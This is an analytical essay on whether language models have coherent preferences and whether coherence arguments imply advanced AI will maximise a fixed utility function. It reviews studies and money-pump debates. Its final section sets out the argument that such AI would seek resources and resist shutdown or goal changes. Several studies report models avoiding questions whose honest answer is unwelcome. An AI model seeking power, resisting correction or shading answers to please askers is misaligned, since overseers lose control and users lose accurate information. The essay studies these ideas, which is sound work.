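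Each of the 20 two-step processes had two starting states and two final ones. If one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%, and the endings have utilities 1 and 0, the starts should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. As a control, the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, and the fit was poor. So the test could fail, and the models' rankings do reflect which outcomes usually follow from which states, but this doesn't show that the models can make a plan and carry it out.

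The open questions came closest to testing behaviour. One asked which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. But the model was still answering a hypothetical question, so its answer shows only that the ranking holds when the question is asked differently.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the predicted utilities explained the model's choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This should encourage a realist about utility, but it doesn't show that changing the internal activity would change the model's choices.

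### Always answering A

Even the best models sometimes gave the same letter when the options were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues argue that such a model can still have preferences to measure, because always answering A is how it expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Pooling the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the pooled answers predicted left-out choices better across many models.

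The same answers fit another explanation. Suppose the utilities are 1 for $1,000, 2 for the car, 2.2 for $3,000 and 3 for $10,000, and the model adds 0.5 to whichever option is labeled A. It will then answer A in both orders when comparing $3,000 with the car, and choose consistently in the other two comparisons. The model slightly prefers the $3,000 to the car rather than being indifferent, but the 0.5 added for the letter outweighs the 0.2 difference in utility. Pooling would improve the predictions here too, because it cancels the effect of the letter.

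The answers also don't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one option. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answered A in both orders, it would have no precise exchange rate between cars and money, and the rate implied by the fitted utilities would be a product of the fitting.

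### A slightly better outcome

If the fitted utilities mostly record coarse grades, testing outcomes that differ only slightly should reveal this. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did such a test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They checked the resulting seven-step ladders with another model and kept 100. They then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model with a stable ranking should choose a stronger version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a weaker one.

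Averaged over 16 model configurations, 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never fell. A single fall is enough for a sequence to fail, so if falls were independent, a fall at about one step in twelve would produce this figure. Confusion about which version was stronger is unlikely to explain the falls, because the models picked the stronger version 97.3% of the time when they compared two directly. If a model chooses step 4 over some statement, that statement over step 5, and step 5 over step 4, its choices form a cycle. A random sample of three outcomes from a list of 500 would seldom reveal such a cycle, because it would seldom include two such close neighbours.

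Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models did not clearly do better. Letting a model reason before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but it did not help every model.

| Model | Sequences that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
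| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, reached 60.0%. The average also varied by subject. Without reasoning, it was 68% for outcomes about life and species and 38% for those about personal freedom.

The models' choices were still far from random. A formula that used the step number and the identity of the comparison statement predicted left-out choices with a score of 91.8%, where guessing would score 50%. When the researchers shuffled the step numbers, the score fell to 66.4%. It stayed above 50% because some comparison statements are easy to beat whatever the step, so the ladder doesn't account for all of the formula's success.

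A similar check works with prices. A model might judge one hotel to be worth $40 more than a second, and the second $30 more than a third. If those judgments come from one utility function with a fixed value per dollar, the first hotel must be worth $70 more than the third. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests dollar judgments that models make on behalf of a person who has described their tastes. Judgments that don't add up are evidence against a single utility function of this kind, but a model could pass the test without its values matching the person's.

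### The same question inside a task

*Utility Engineering* included many checks that changed the wording or context of the questions but not the model's task. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typos, renamed the options, or put the questions after a long software log.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models make the same choices when asked directly as when writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as vibes and life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of contexts and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of cases, where chance would give about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with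 differences in 33 of 60 cases, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

In a second experiment, they fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. When the context changed, the categories stayed in broadly the same order, but the order within a category often changed, and exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A modest shift in utilities can change exchange rates this much partly because of how researchers calculate the rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving *N* lives in a country with the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is 0.5 and a new context lowers *b* by 0.45, it takes *e*^0.9, or about 2.5, times as many lives to reach the same utility.

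A defender could reply that the contexts change the outcomes. Choosing what to put in a Reddit post differs from choosing what should happen in the world, just as taking the last big apple differs from taking one of several. We could then fit all the answers with one utility function by counting the kind of text as part of each outcome. But we could no longer use the utilities fitted to bare questions to predict what the model writes on Reddit, which is what someone deploying it there wants to know.

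### Choosing a task and having to do it

A language model that says it would like a kayak is stating a hypothetical preference, because it never gets one. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles that models state with their choices in detailed scenarios and found substantial divergence, according to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026). But those scenarios were hypothetical too. For example, a model might first say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, and then decide what to do as the controller of an imaginary trolley.

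Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made that criticism and gave 20 models choices with a real consequence, because the model had to start on the task it picked. In one experiment, the model could do a set number of items or twice as many. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. The comparison held output length fixed, so a general wish to write less doesn't explain the difference.

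In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome. The estimated effect was −310 points on the Elo chess rating scale, which means the models would choose such a question over an otherwise equal one only about 14% of the time. Someone who deploys one of these models can use that result without deciding whether the model minds giving bad news.

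More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the cycle rate. But the researchers counted individual choices with the options in random order, so a model that always answered A would in effect pick questions at random and produce many cycles. When they left out models with a strong bias towards one position, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60, and a rank-based measure was no longer significant. For work tasks from 44 occupations, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. Pooling the choices from both orders would have turned the cycles caused by position bias into ties. The trend with capability therefore depends partly on whether we count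 a habit of answering A as indifference or as inconsistency.

### Offering a model what it prefers

People who want something usually work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They first repeated the fitting procedure from *Utility Engineering* on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told the model that it was in a competition and that, if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged each pair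 of entries without seeing the prompts.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row is 48.7% to 53.6%, so utility had at most a small effect on average. The win rate also didn't rise as the gap in utility between the outcomes grew.

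This row alone doesn't prove that the utilities failed to motivate the models. If a maximiser has no reason to save effort, it should write as well as it can for any outcome it likes, and the two entries would be equally good. But the models wrote better when pleaded with to try harder, and no better when offered 1,000 saved lives than when offered nothing. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as how far a model uses its relevant capabilities towards a given goal, and by that standard these models left some of their capability unused.

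The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Harmful outcomes did make their writing worse, which might suggest that they did believe. But the researchers chose harms that training had probably taught models to avoid, so the worse writing could have been a learned reaction to the words. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models available.

Preferences may show up more clearly in behaviours other than writing quality. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that those preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for different lengths of time in a task that led to a donation, depending on who would receive it. A model may therefore work longer for a cause it ranks highly without writing any better.

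*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models care about a partner's payoff and about the environment, first from standard one-off questions and then from their moves in strategic games. Every model seemed to care a lot about the environment in its answers, but substantially less in the games. By both methods, the models put almost no weight on inequality. The estimates depend on assumptions about how players make mistakes, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, someone who used the answers to predict the moves would have expected more concern for the environment than the models showed.

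### A protocol for the next model

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant prefers some office tasks to others, and whether this will affect its work.

1. **Fix the outcomes before collecting any choices.** List 40 tasks and decide what else counts, such as the length of the output or who is asking. If the assistant later chooses in a cycle, don't remove the cycle by adding a new distinction.
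2. **Fit the utilities on one set of choices.** Forty tasks form 780 pairs. Ask about 500 of them in both orders, and record how often the order decides the answer before pooling. Include slightly longer or shorter versions of the same task, because a coarse ranking can pass without them.
3. **Test them on different choices.** Predict the other 280 pairs first. Then predict something that isn't an answer to a question, such as which task the assistant starts when it has both in its inbox, or how long it keeps trying when a task goes wrong. Write down in advance which results would count as failures.
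4. **Vary the wording and the job.** Paraphrase the questions, then put the same choice inside an email, a report and a piece of code. Keep the original utilities when predicting the new answers. Refitting them for each context would hide any failure to carry over.
5. **Compare the predictions with those of a rule that has no utility function.** For pairs, the rule could copy the assistant's answer to the most similarly worded pair already seen. For the quality of its work, the rule could be that the assistant does equally well whatever it is offered. On Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks, that rule predicts a win rate of 50%, and the utilities did no better.

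## Test whether avoiding exploitation requires a utility function

We learn little about machines that nobody has built yet from testing one assistant. The coherence argument is meant to cover those machines too. Its premises are that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will follow a dominated strategy in some situation, and that sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies. Its conclusion is that we can describe sufficiently advanced agents as maximising expected utility. An agent with cyclic preferences that pays to trade fruit in a circle loses money for nothing, but cyclic preferences are only one way to lack a utility function.

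### Losses that follow from inconsistency

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* supports the argument with a series of losses. Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with an orange and five apples, three fewer than she started with. If she liked each new basket at least as much as the one before, no utility function that increases with the number of apples fits her trades.

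Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. She will value a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. She will therefore trade a whole apple for it and get 0.8 apples back however the coin lands.

Yudkowsky also shows how a player can lose money in the coin-flip version of the Allais paradox. If the coin lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million for certain when a switch is set to A, or a 90% chance of $5 million when it is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move it back. Compared with leaving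 the switch at A, she loses one penny if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

But this only works on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knows she would pay to move the switch back, she can leave it at A and lose nothing. She could also pay the first penny and resolve not to touch the switch again, though after tails she would have to act against her preference for the certain million. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives more careful arguments in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), but those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

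Yudkowsky says in a note that nothing in his essay is a theorem, and that his examples only suggest such a theorem ought to exist. He thinks the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration.

### What the theorems assume

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, looked up the results that people cite for the coherence argument. He found none stating that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser.

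| Result | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences that meet the four axioms fit an expected utility function | Any link between the axioms and losses |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | The same kind of result, from other axioms | Any link between the axioms and losses |
| Dutch book arguments | People whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | Any restriction on preferences |
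| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | Policies that aren't dominated maximise expected utility for some probabilities | An argument for complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose a farmer has to plant one crop before she knows the weather, and the table shows what each crop is worth to her.

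| Crop | Dry summer | Wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 6 | 0 |
| Rice | 0 | 6 |
| Barley | 4 | 4 |

No crop is dominated, and each is the best choice for some probability of a dry summer. Barley is best if that probability is between 1/3 and 2/3. Now suppose barley is worth only 2 in either kind of summer. Neither wheat nor rice beats it in both, but tossing a coin between them does, because it yields 3 on average whatever the weather. Barley is also no longer best for any probability, since at least one of wheat and rice always has an expected value of at least 3. In general, a policy that no other policy or random mixture of policies dominates is best for some set of probabilities, all greater than zero.

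So the theorem derives probabilities just from avoiding dominated policies, but it assumes utilities, because we had to put the numbers in the table before we started. A farmer with no ranking of some of the possible harvests couldn't have filled it in. We also valued the coin toss at the average of 6 and 0, which already assumes that she maximises expected utility when she knows the chances.

One critic told Thornley that his title was wrong because these are theorems and they concern coherence. Thornley agreed to call them coherence theorems in that looser sense, but replied that they still don't supply the first premise of the argument.

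### Trading an egg for an album

The missing premise matters most when an agent has preferential gaps. Thornley gives the example of an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none if we add a dollar to the egg.

Adding a dollar isn't a conclusive test for a gap. A person might be indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg with a dollar, but still prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Her preferences would be complete but not transitive. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly which rationality conditions must hold for such tests to reveal incompleteness.

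Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg without it, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, and knows that it will get two offers:

1. It can keep A or trade it for B.
2. If it took B, it can keep B or trade it for A-minus.

The agent has no preference against either trade, so it might make both. It would then have only the egg, when it could have kept both the egg and the dollar. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

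Unlike the agent with cyclic preferences, this one has no preference that makes it trade. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. By the second offer it has turned down A, and A-minus is strictly worse than A, so it keeps B. Keeping B doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

The rule won't force the agent to act against its preferences in other cases, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it plans ahead. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X because X is worse than A, but the agent likes Y even less than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. An agent that knew this choice was coming would never have turned down A, so the case doesn't arise.

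Gustafsson has a version of the pump in which the agent's preferences do compel each step. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, a premise he calls decision-tree separability. Taking A-minus at the second offer therefore can't be irrational, since A is gone and the agent doesn't prefer B to A-minus. But making both trades is irrational, so the mistake must be at the first offer. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires the agent to keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B. He then constructs a sequence in which this requirement, together with the agent's preferences, leads to a loss.

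Thornley's rule violates separability, because what the agent does at the second offer depends on what it turned down at the first. Gustafsson may still be right about what rationality requires. But the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced agents will do, so it needs the premise that they will ignore what they have turned down. It is hard to see why they would, since remembering it takes little effort and saves them a dollar.

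### Hammond's derivation

The economist Peter Hammond derived expected utility in 1988 without mentioning losses at all. He considered rules that say which options are acceptable at every point in a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. The rule may accept several options but must always accept at least one. He then assumed the following:

1. Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same ones in both.
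2. What is acceptable at a choice point doesn't depend on how the agent got there.
3. The rule covers every finite tree that one could build from the consequences.
4. Small changes in the probabilities never make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable.

A rule meets all four conditions exactly when it maximises expected utility. With a fifth condition and some assumptions about which consequences are available, we can also derive the agent's own probabilities.

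The independence axiom follows from the first three conditions. Suppose an agent would choose lottery L over lottery M. A coin toss gives it a third lottery, N, on heads, and a choice between L and M on tails. By condition 2, it chooses L after tails, just as it would have without the toss. If it has to choose before the toss instead, it can achieve the same consequences, so by condition 1 it must again choose L for tails. Its preference between L and M therefore doesn't change when we mix both with N.

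The same conditions rule out the gap between the egg and the album. Suppose the agent can get any of A, A-minus and B, and we arrange the tree so that it can take B at once or go on to choose between A and A-minus. It would never choose A-minus there, so by condition 1, A-minus is unacceptable however we arrange the tree. Now suppose the agent can take A at once or go on to choose between B and A-minus. By condition 2, both would be acceptable at that later choice, so it must not go on, and only A is acceptable. But if it can take A-minus at once or go on to choose between A and B, condition 2 makes B acceptable too, which is a contradiction.

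An agent that applies Thornley's idea to whole plans ends up with A or B in all three trees, so it meets condition 1. It violates condition 2, which plays the same role here as Gustafsson's separability. Anyone who thinks agents should ignore the past has a reason to accept condition 2, but an agent with gaps has a good reason to reject it.

We could try to restore condition 2 by treating "the egg without the dollar, after turning down the egg with it" as a separate consequence. Hammond's framework requires this, since the consequences must include everything that ought to affect the decision. But condition 3 then depends on what the agent would do if we offered it that consequence when it had never turned anything down. Such a choice is impossible, as with the redescribed lotteries in the dispute between Pettigrew and Buchak. So the argument also relies heavily on condition 3, and condition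 4 assumes continuity.

### Filling in the gaps

Yudkowsky's conclusion is about how an agent's choices look from outside, so a defender might fill each gap in the agent's preferences with whatever it chooses. If the agent takes B over A in one trial, we record that it prefers B to A. If it takes A-minus over B in a separate trial, we record that it prefers A-minus to B. Since it also prefers A to A-minus, the recorded preferences form a cycle, and a trader can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences.

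But to take the agent's dollar, the trader has to make these offers in a single sequence, and an agent following Thornley's rule will then stop after the first trade. The cycle comes from combining choices the agent made in different circumstances.

A more serious reply is that the agent would gain by filling in the gaps in its preferences. John Wentworth had once argued that incomplete preferences needn't lead to dominated strategies, but *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that they do. In its example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3, while John values them at 2, 3 and 1.

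The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If we treated the missing preferences as ties, mushroom and pepperoni would both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the pair's preference for pepperoni.

Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. They can decide in advance which trades to accept.

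| Plan | Result | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only anchovy for mushroom | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni for anchovy | Mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept both trades | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

If each vetoes any trade he dislikes, they refuse both trades. Each would gain 0.5 by signing a contract in which John gives up his veto on anchovy and David gives up his on pepperoni. The chance of anchovy stays at one half, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. Together they now rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

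When the trades aren't equally likely, the contract has to be random. If the offer of pepperoni comes 3/4 of the time, David would lower his average from 2.5 to 2.25 by giving up his veto completely. But if he gives it up with probability 1/3, the chance of anchovy stays at 3/4, and both men gain 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these has an incentive to complete its preferences. They present this as a sketch, and note that it assumes both men expect the same offers. The argument also assumes that the men ignore the future when they trade but not when they sign the contract.

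Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto, not from the gaps. He proposed that the agent avoid any whole sequence of trades if another is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. This rule forbids refusing both trades and allows the other three plans, so the pair doesn't need a contract.

However, each of the three permitted plans also fits some complete ranking. For example, accepting only anchovy for mushroom fits a ranking with anchovy at the top. If David's utilities count for between 1/3 and 2/3 of a weighted average of the two men's utilities, accepting both trades is best. If they count for more, accepting only anchovy for mushroom is best, and if they count for less, accepting only pepperoni for anchovy is. This is the farmer's problem again, with the two men in place of the two kinds of weather. By the same mathematics as the complete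 class theorem, any plan that no other plan or mixture of plans dominates is best for some weighting of the utility functions.

So an agent that follows Thornley's rule for sequences, and also compares random plans, behaves as if it had picked one utility function and kept to it. One commenter argued that the rule completes the agent's preferences a little with each choice. Thornley agreed that the preferences may move toward completeness, but only if the agent faces a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

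### When the agent doesn't know what is coming

Wentworth objected that a real agent that plans ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can use probabilities. If there is an even chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy, accepting anchovy now is a lottery over toppings, and the agent can compare that lottery with keeping its mushroom.

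This works for offers the agent has thought of. But suppose somebody offers it the egg or the album on Monday, and it takes the egg. On Tuesday somebody unexpectedly offers it a choice between an identical album and an identical egg with a dollar, and it takes the album. It now has an egg and an album, but it would also have a dollar if it had taken the album on Monday and the egg on Tuesday.

Thornley would blame this loss on the agent's ignorance, but an equally ignorant agent that valued every egg at least as highly as an album would have taken the egg with the dollar on Tuesday and lost nothing. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator has the same advantage if he applies one price per life to every decision. The agent with a gap in its preferences could protect itself by treating Monday's choice as a fixed ranking, but that would fill the gap. This seems to be the best argument for completing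 the preferences of agents that often face unexpected offers.

### Petersen's agent and the mule

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that incomplete preferences need not lead to sure losses. Petersen adapted a choice rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Bradley argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. This condition guarantees that some complete ranking is compatible with the preferences.

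Petersen's agent chooses among the plans it finds acceptable now, except any that another plan strictly beat at an earlier point. In the egg and album example, it again keeps B at the second offer. Petersen proved that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain in a tree whose structure it knows. This also holds with chance events if the agent works backwards from its last choice or commits to a plan at the start. If it makes a new plan at every step, the result also requires that the probabilities of those events not depend on what the agent plans to do after they are settled.

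He then asked whether the agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. His example was a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it didn't prefer the hay, and next time it might choose the water.

Unexpected options can make some of the agent's choices less arbitrary, but Petersen proved a limit to this. Suppose there are several versions of the egg, with different amounts of money added, and several versions of the album. The agent may have to rule out the poorer versions, but it will always be free to choose either the best egg or the best album. More generally, if the agent can rank options within groups but not across them, it can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

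Wentworth was not convinced. He described Petersen's agent as choosing one of several plans at the start and then acting as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If we care about what the agent does afterwards, he argued, the fact that it could have chosen a different plan doesn't help much. This objection matters for proposals to use preferential gaps to build AI that accepts being shut down. Petersen replied that the set of plans the agent finds acceptable at the start does matter, because it shows which outcomes the agent doesn't mind exchanging.

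Restarting the agent many times would show part of the difference. The agent with the gap would take the egg in some runs and the album in others, and adding a dollar to the egg might not change that. An agent with one fixed utility function would mix its choices only if it valued the two exactly equally, and the dollar would break that tie. But an agent that drew a new utility function for each run could behave like the agent with the gap if the value of the egg varied by much more than a dollar. The random utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models work in a similar way.

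So Wentworth's description seems right about a single run in which the agent knows its options. But to predict what the agent will do, we would need to know before the run which utility function will fit, and we can't. All we could say in advance is that the agent won't end up with A-minus when it could have had A.

Avoiding sure losses also leaves some choices between gambles unsettled. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and we add a dollar to the first box. Each box is equally likely to contain either item, so the first offers better prizes at the same odds. But however the coin lands, the agent must compare an egg with an album, and the dollar doesn't settle that comparison. An agent that took the second box would therefore never learn that it had got something it liked less. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance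 for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality still requires preferring the first box.

### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The coherence argument assumes that every violation of the axioms makes an agent exploitable and that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts both claims. His main example of an axiom without a money pump argument is continuity. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to model behaviour.

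Suppose an agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without limit. The agent violates continuity, and we may think it is wasting its money, but this isn't a guaranteed loss because each penny slightly lowers its risk. Bales adds that an AI designed to promote wellbeing might have such preferences if it counted the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

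He also points out that successful organisations tolerate cyclic preferences. If a company's board decides by majority vote, three directors who each have consistent rankings can collectively prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Competition hasn't eliminated majority voting, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other benefits.

An agent that is exploitable in theory loses nothing unless somebody exploits it or events come in the wrong order. An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences and have something to trade. Satisfying the axioms wouldn't protect the agent from fraud, threats or people who understand the stock market better than it does.

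Satisfying them also has drawbacks. The developers could have spent the effort on something else, such as making the system better at finance. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail, though the agent may be able to approximate it. An AI with cyclic preferences may also not want its successor to be consistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that reliably prefers A to C will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, and the original AI would see this as paying for a worse outcome.

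Bales concludes that optimisation will probably push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they often face or where exploitation is a real danger. This is much weaker than the original conclusion but easier to believe, because it requires only that training tends to remove losses that occur often enough to matter, not that a system satisfies completeness for every pair of options.

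### Worse off by whose standard?

As in the fruit cycle, these count as losses only if the agent cares about what it gave up. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in a note about money. He suggests that anyone who asks why it matters who has the penny think of it as time instead, since nobody gets the time back and a capable agent can usually turn time into something else it wants.

That is reasonable for most agents we would call capable, but it is still an assumption about their preferences.

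The fewer strict preferences an agent has, the fewer strategies are dominated for it. In the extreme case, the agent has a preferential gap between every two different options, so its preferences violate completeness and no utility function represents them. But a trader could take everything the agent owned without making it worse off by its own preferences, because it doesn't prefer keeping its possessions to losing them.

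## Assess the argument that advanced AI will maximise a fixed utility function

Nobody can exploit an agent that has no strict preferences, but there is also little reason to fear one. People who worry about advanced AI have in mind a machine that pursues a goal, acquires the means to achieve it, and stops anyone from changing its goals. The argument that capable machines will be like this has more steps than its short versions include.

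1. Advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies. (Empirical)
2. An agent that doesn't follow dominated strategies chooses as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. (Partly a theorem)
3. That function will rank future states of the world, whatever the agent did to bring them about. (Empirical)
4. The function will stay the same over time and from one situation to the next. (Empirical)
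5. Under most functions of this kind, an agent does better with more resources, and if nobody switches it off or alters its goals. (A theorem in simple models, given a way of counting functions)
6. The functions that training produces will be like most functions in this respect. (Empirical)
7. Advanced AI systems will therefore tend to seek resources and resist being changed. (Conclusion)

Thornley found no theorem that proves agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies without further assumptions, such as complete preferences. Even if we grant that step, most of the argument remains, and it consists mostly of predictions.

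### What the axioms leave open

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah argued that an advanced AI could maximise the expected value of a utility function without having a goal in any ordinary sense. Besides the twitching robot, he described an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A". Each maximises a utility function that rewards whatever it does, and there is no particular way to exploit either.

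Shah argued that these agents needn't be stupid. A machine could contain an excellent model of how the world would respond to each of its actions, with nothing connecting the model to its motors. He agreed that nobody would build such a machine, but we can't derive that from the axioms, because it is a fact about the people who build machines.

Shah later added an argument about a machine that can predict everything exactly. It never faces a lottery, so the independence and continuity axioms don't constrain it. Almost the only requirement left is transitivity, which means that its preferences don't run in a cycle. If the axioms alone showed that AI was dangerous, transitivity alone should show that this machine was dangerous. Shah thought that anyone arguing this must have made a mistake somewhere.

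The same gap affects the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to every acceptable history and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. The worst result of this error is a stubbed toe. The warning makes more sense for a function that is wrong about something general, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. An agent that maximised that function might give everyone pleasant illusions. But the agent would be dangerous because it pursues a goal, which the axioms don't require.

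Shah argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes how a goal-directed agent should think, but gives no reason to expect one. He didn't conclude that advanced AI would be harmless. Reviewing his essay a year later, he wrote, "I do think that we are likely to build goal-directed agents". He later became more confident that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for what it does, could produce very capable systems, and this made him think goal-directed systems more likely.

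Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, accepted Shah's main argument but doubted that it answered anything Yudkowsky had claimed. On her reading, Yudkowsky starts with an agent that has goals and concludes that expected utility maximisation is the right model for it. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, one of the earliest versions of the argument about resources, also assumes goals rather than deriving them. As Shah's essay notes, it defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them. Kosoy agreed with Shah that, without further restrictions, calling such an agent an expected utility maximiser tells us little.

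Shah and Kosoy disagreed about whether a system could plan well without having goals of its own. Shah gave the example of Google Maps, which finds good routes but doesn't try to acquire anything. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a map that its engineers gave it, whereas a system that builds its own detailed model of the world will discover that money, computers and staying switched on are useful for almost anything. She also thought it made little difference whether the system or a person carried out its plans, because a person who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is just an extension of the machine.

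A system can know that something is useful without trying to get it. But suppose a hospital asks a planning system for the fastest way to shorten its waiting times, and the system scores plans only by the resulting waiting times. The highest-scoring plan may well include poaching staff from every other hospital in the region. Whether a system proposes such a plan depends on what it scores, so we need to know what designers or training will make it score.

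### Grace on pressure towards coherence

Grace agrees that an agent could be coherent without being goal-directed, but thinks this matters less than it seems to. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She describes three routes by which this could happen:

- An agent may notice that its own preferences conflict, and revise them.
- Its designers, or a selection process that rewards success, may make it more coherent.
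- Coherent agents may do better than incoherent ones in competition.

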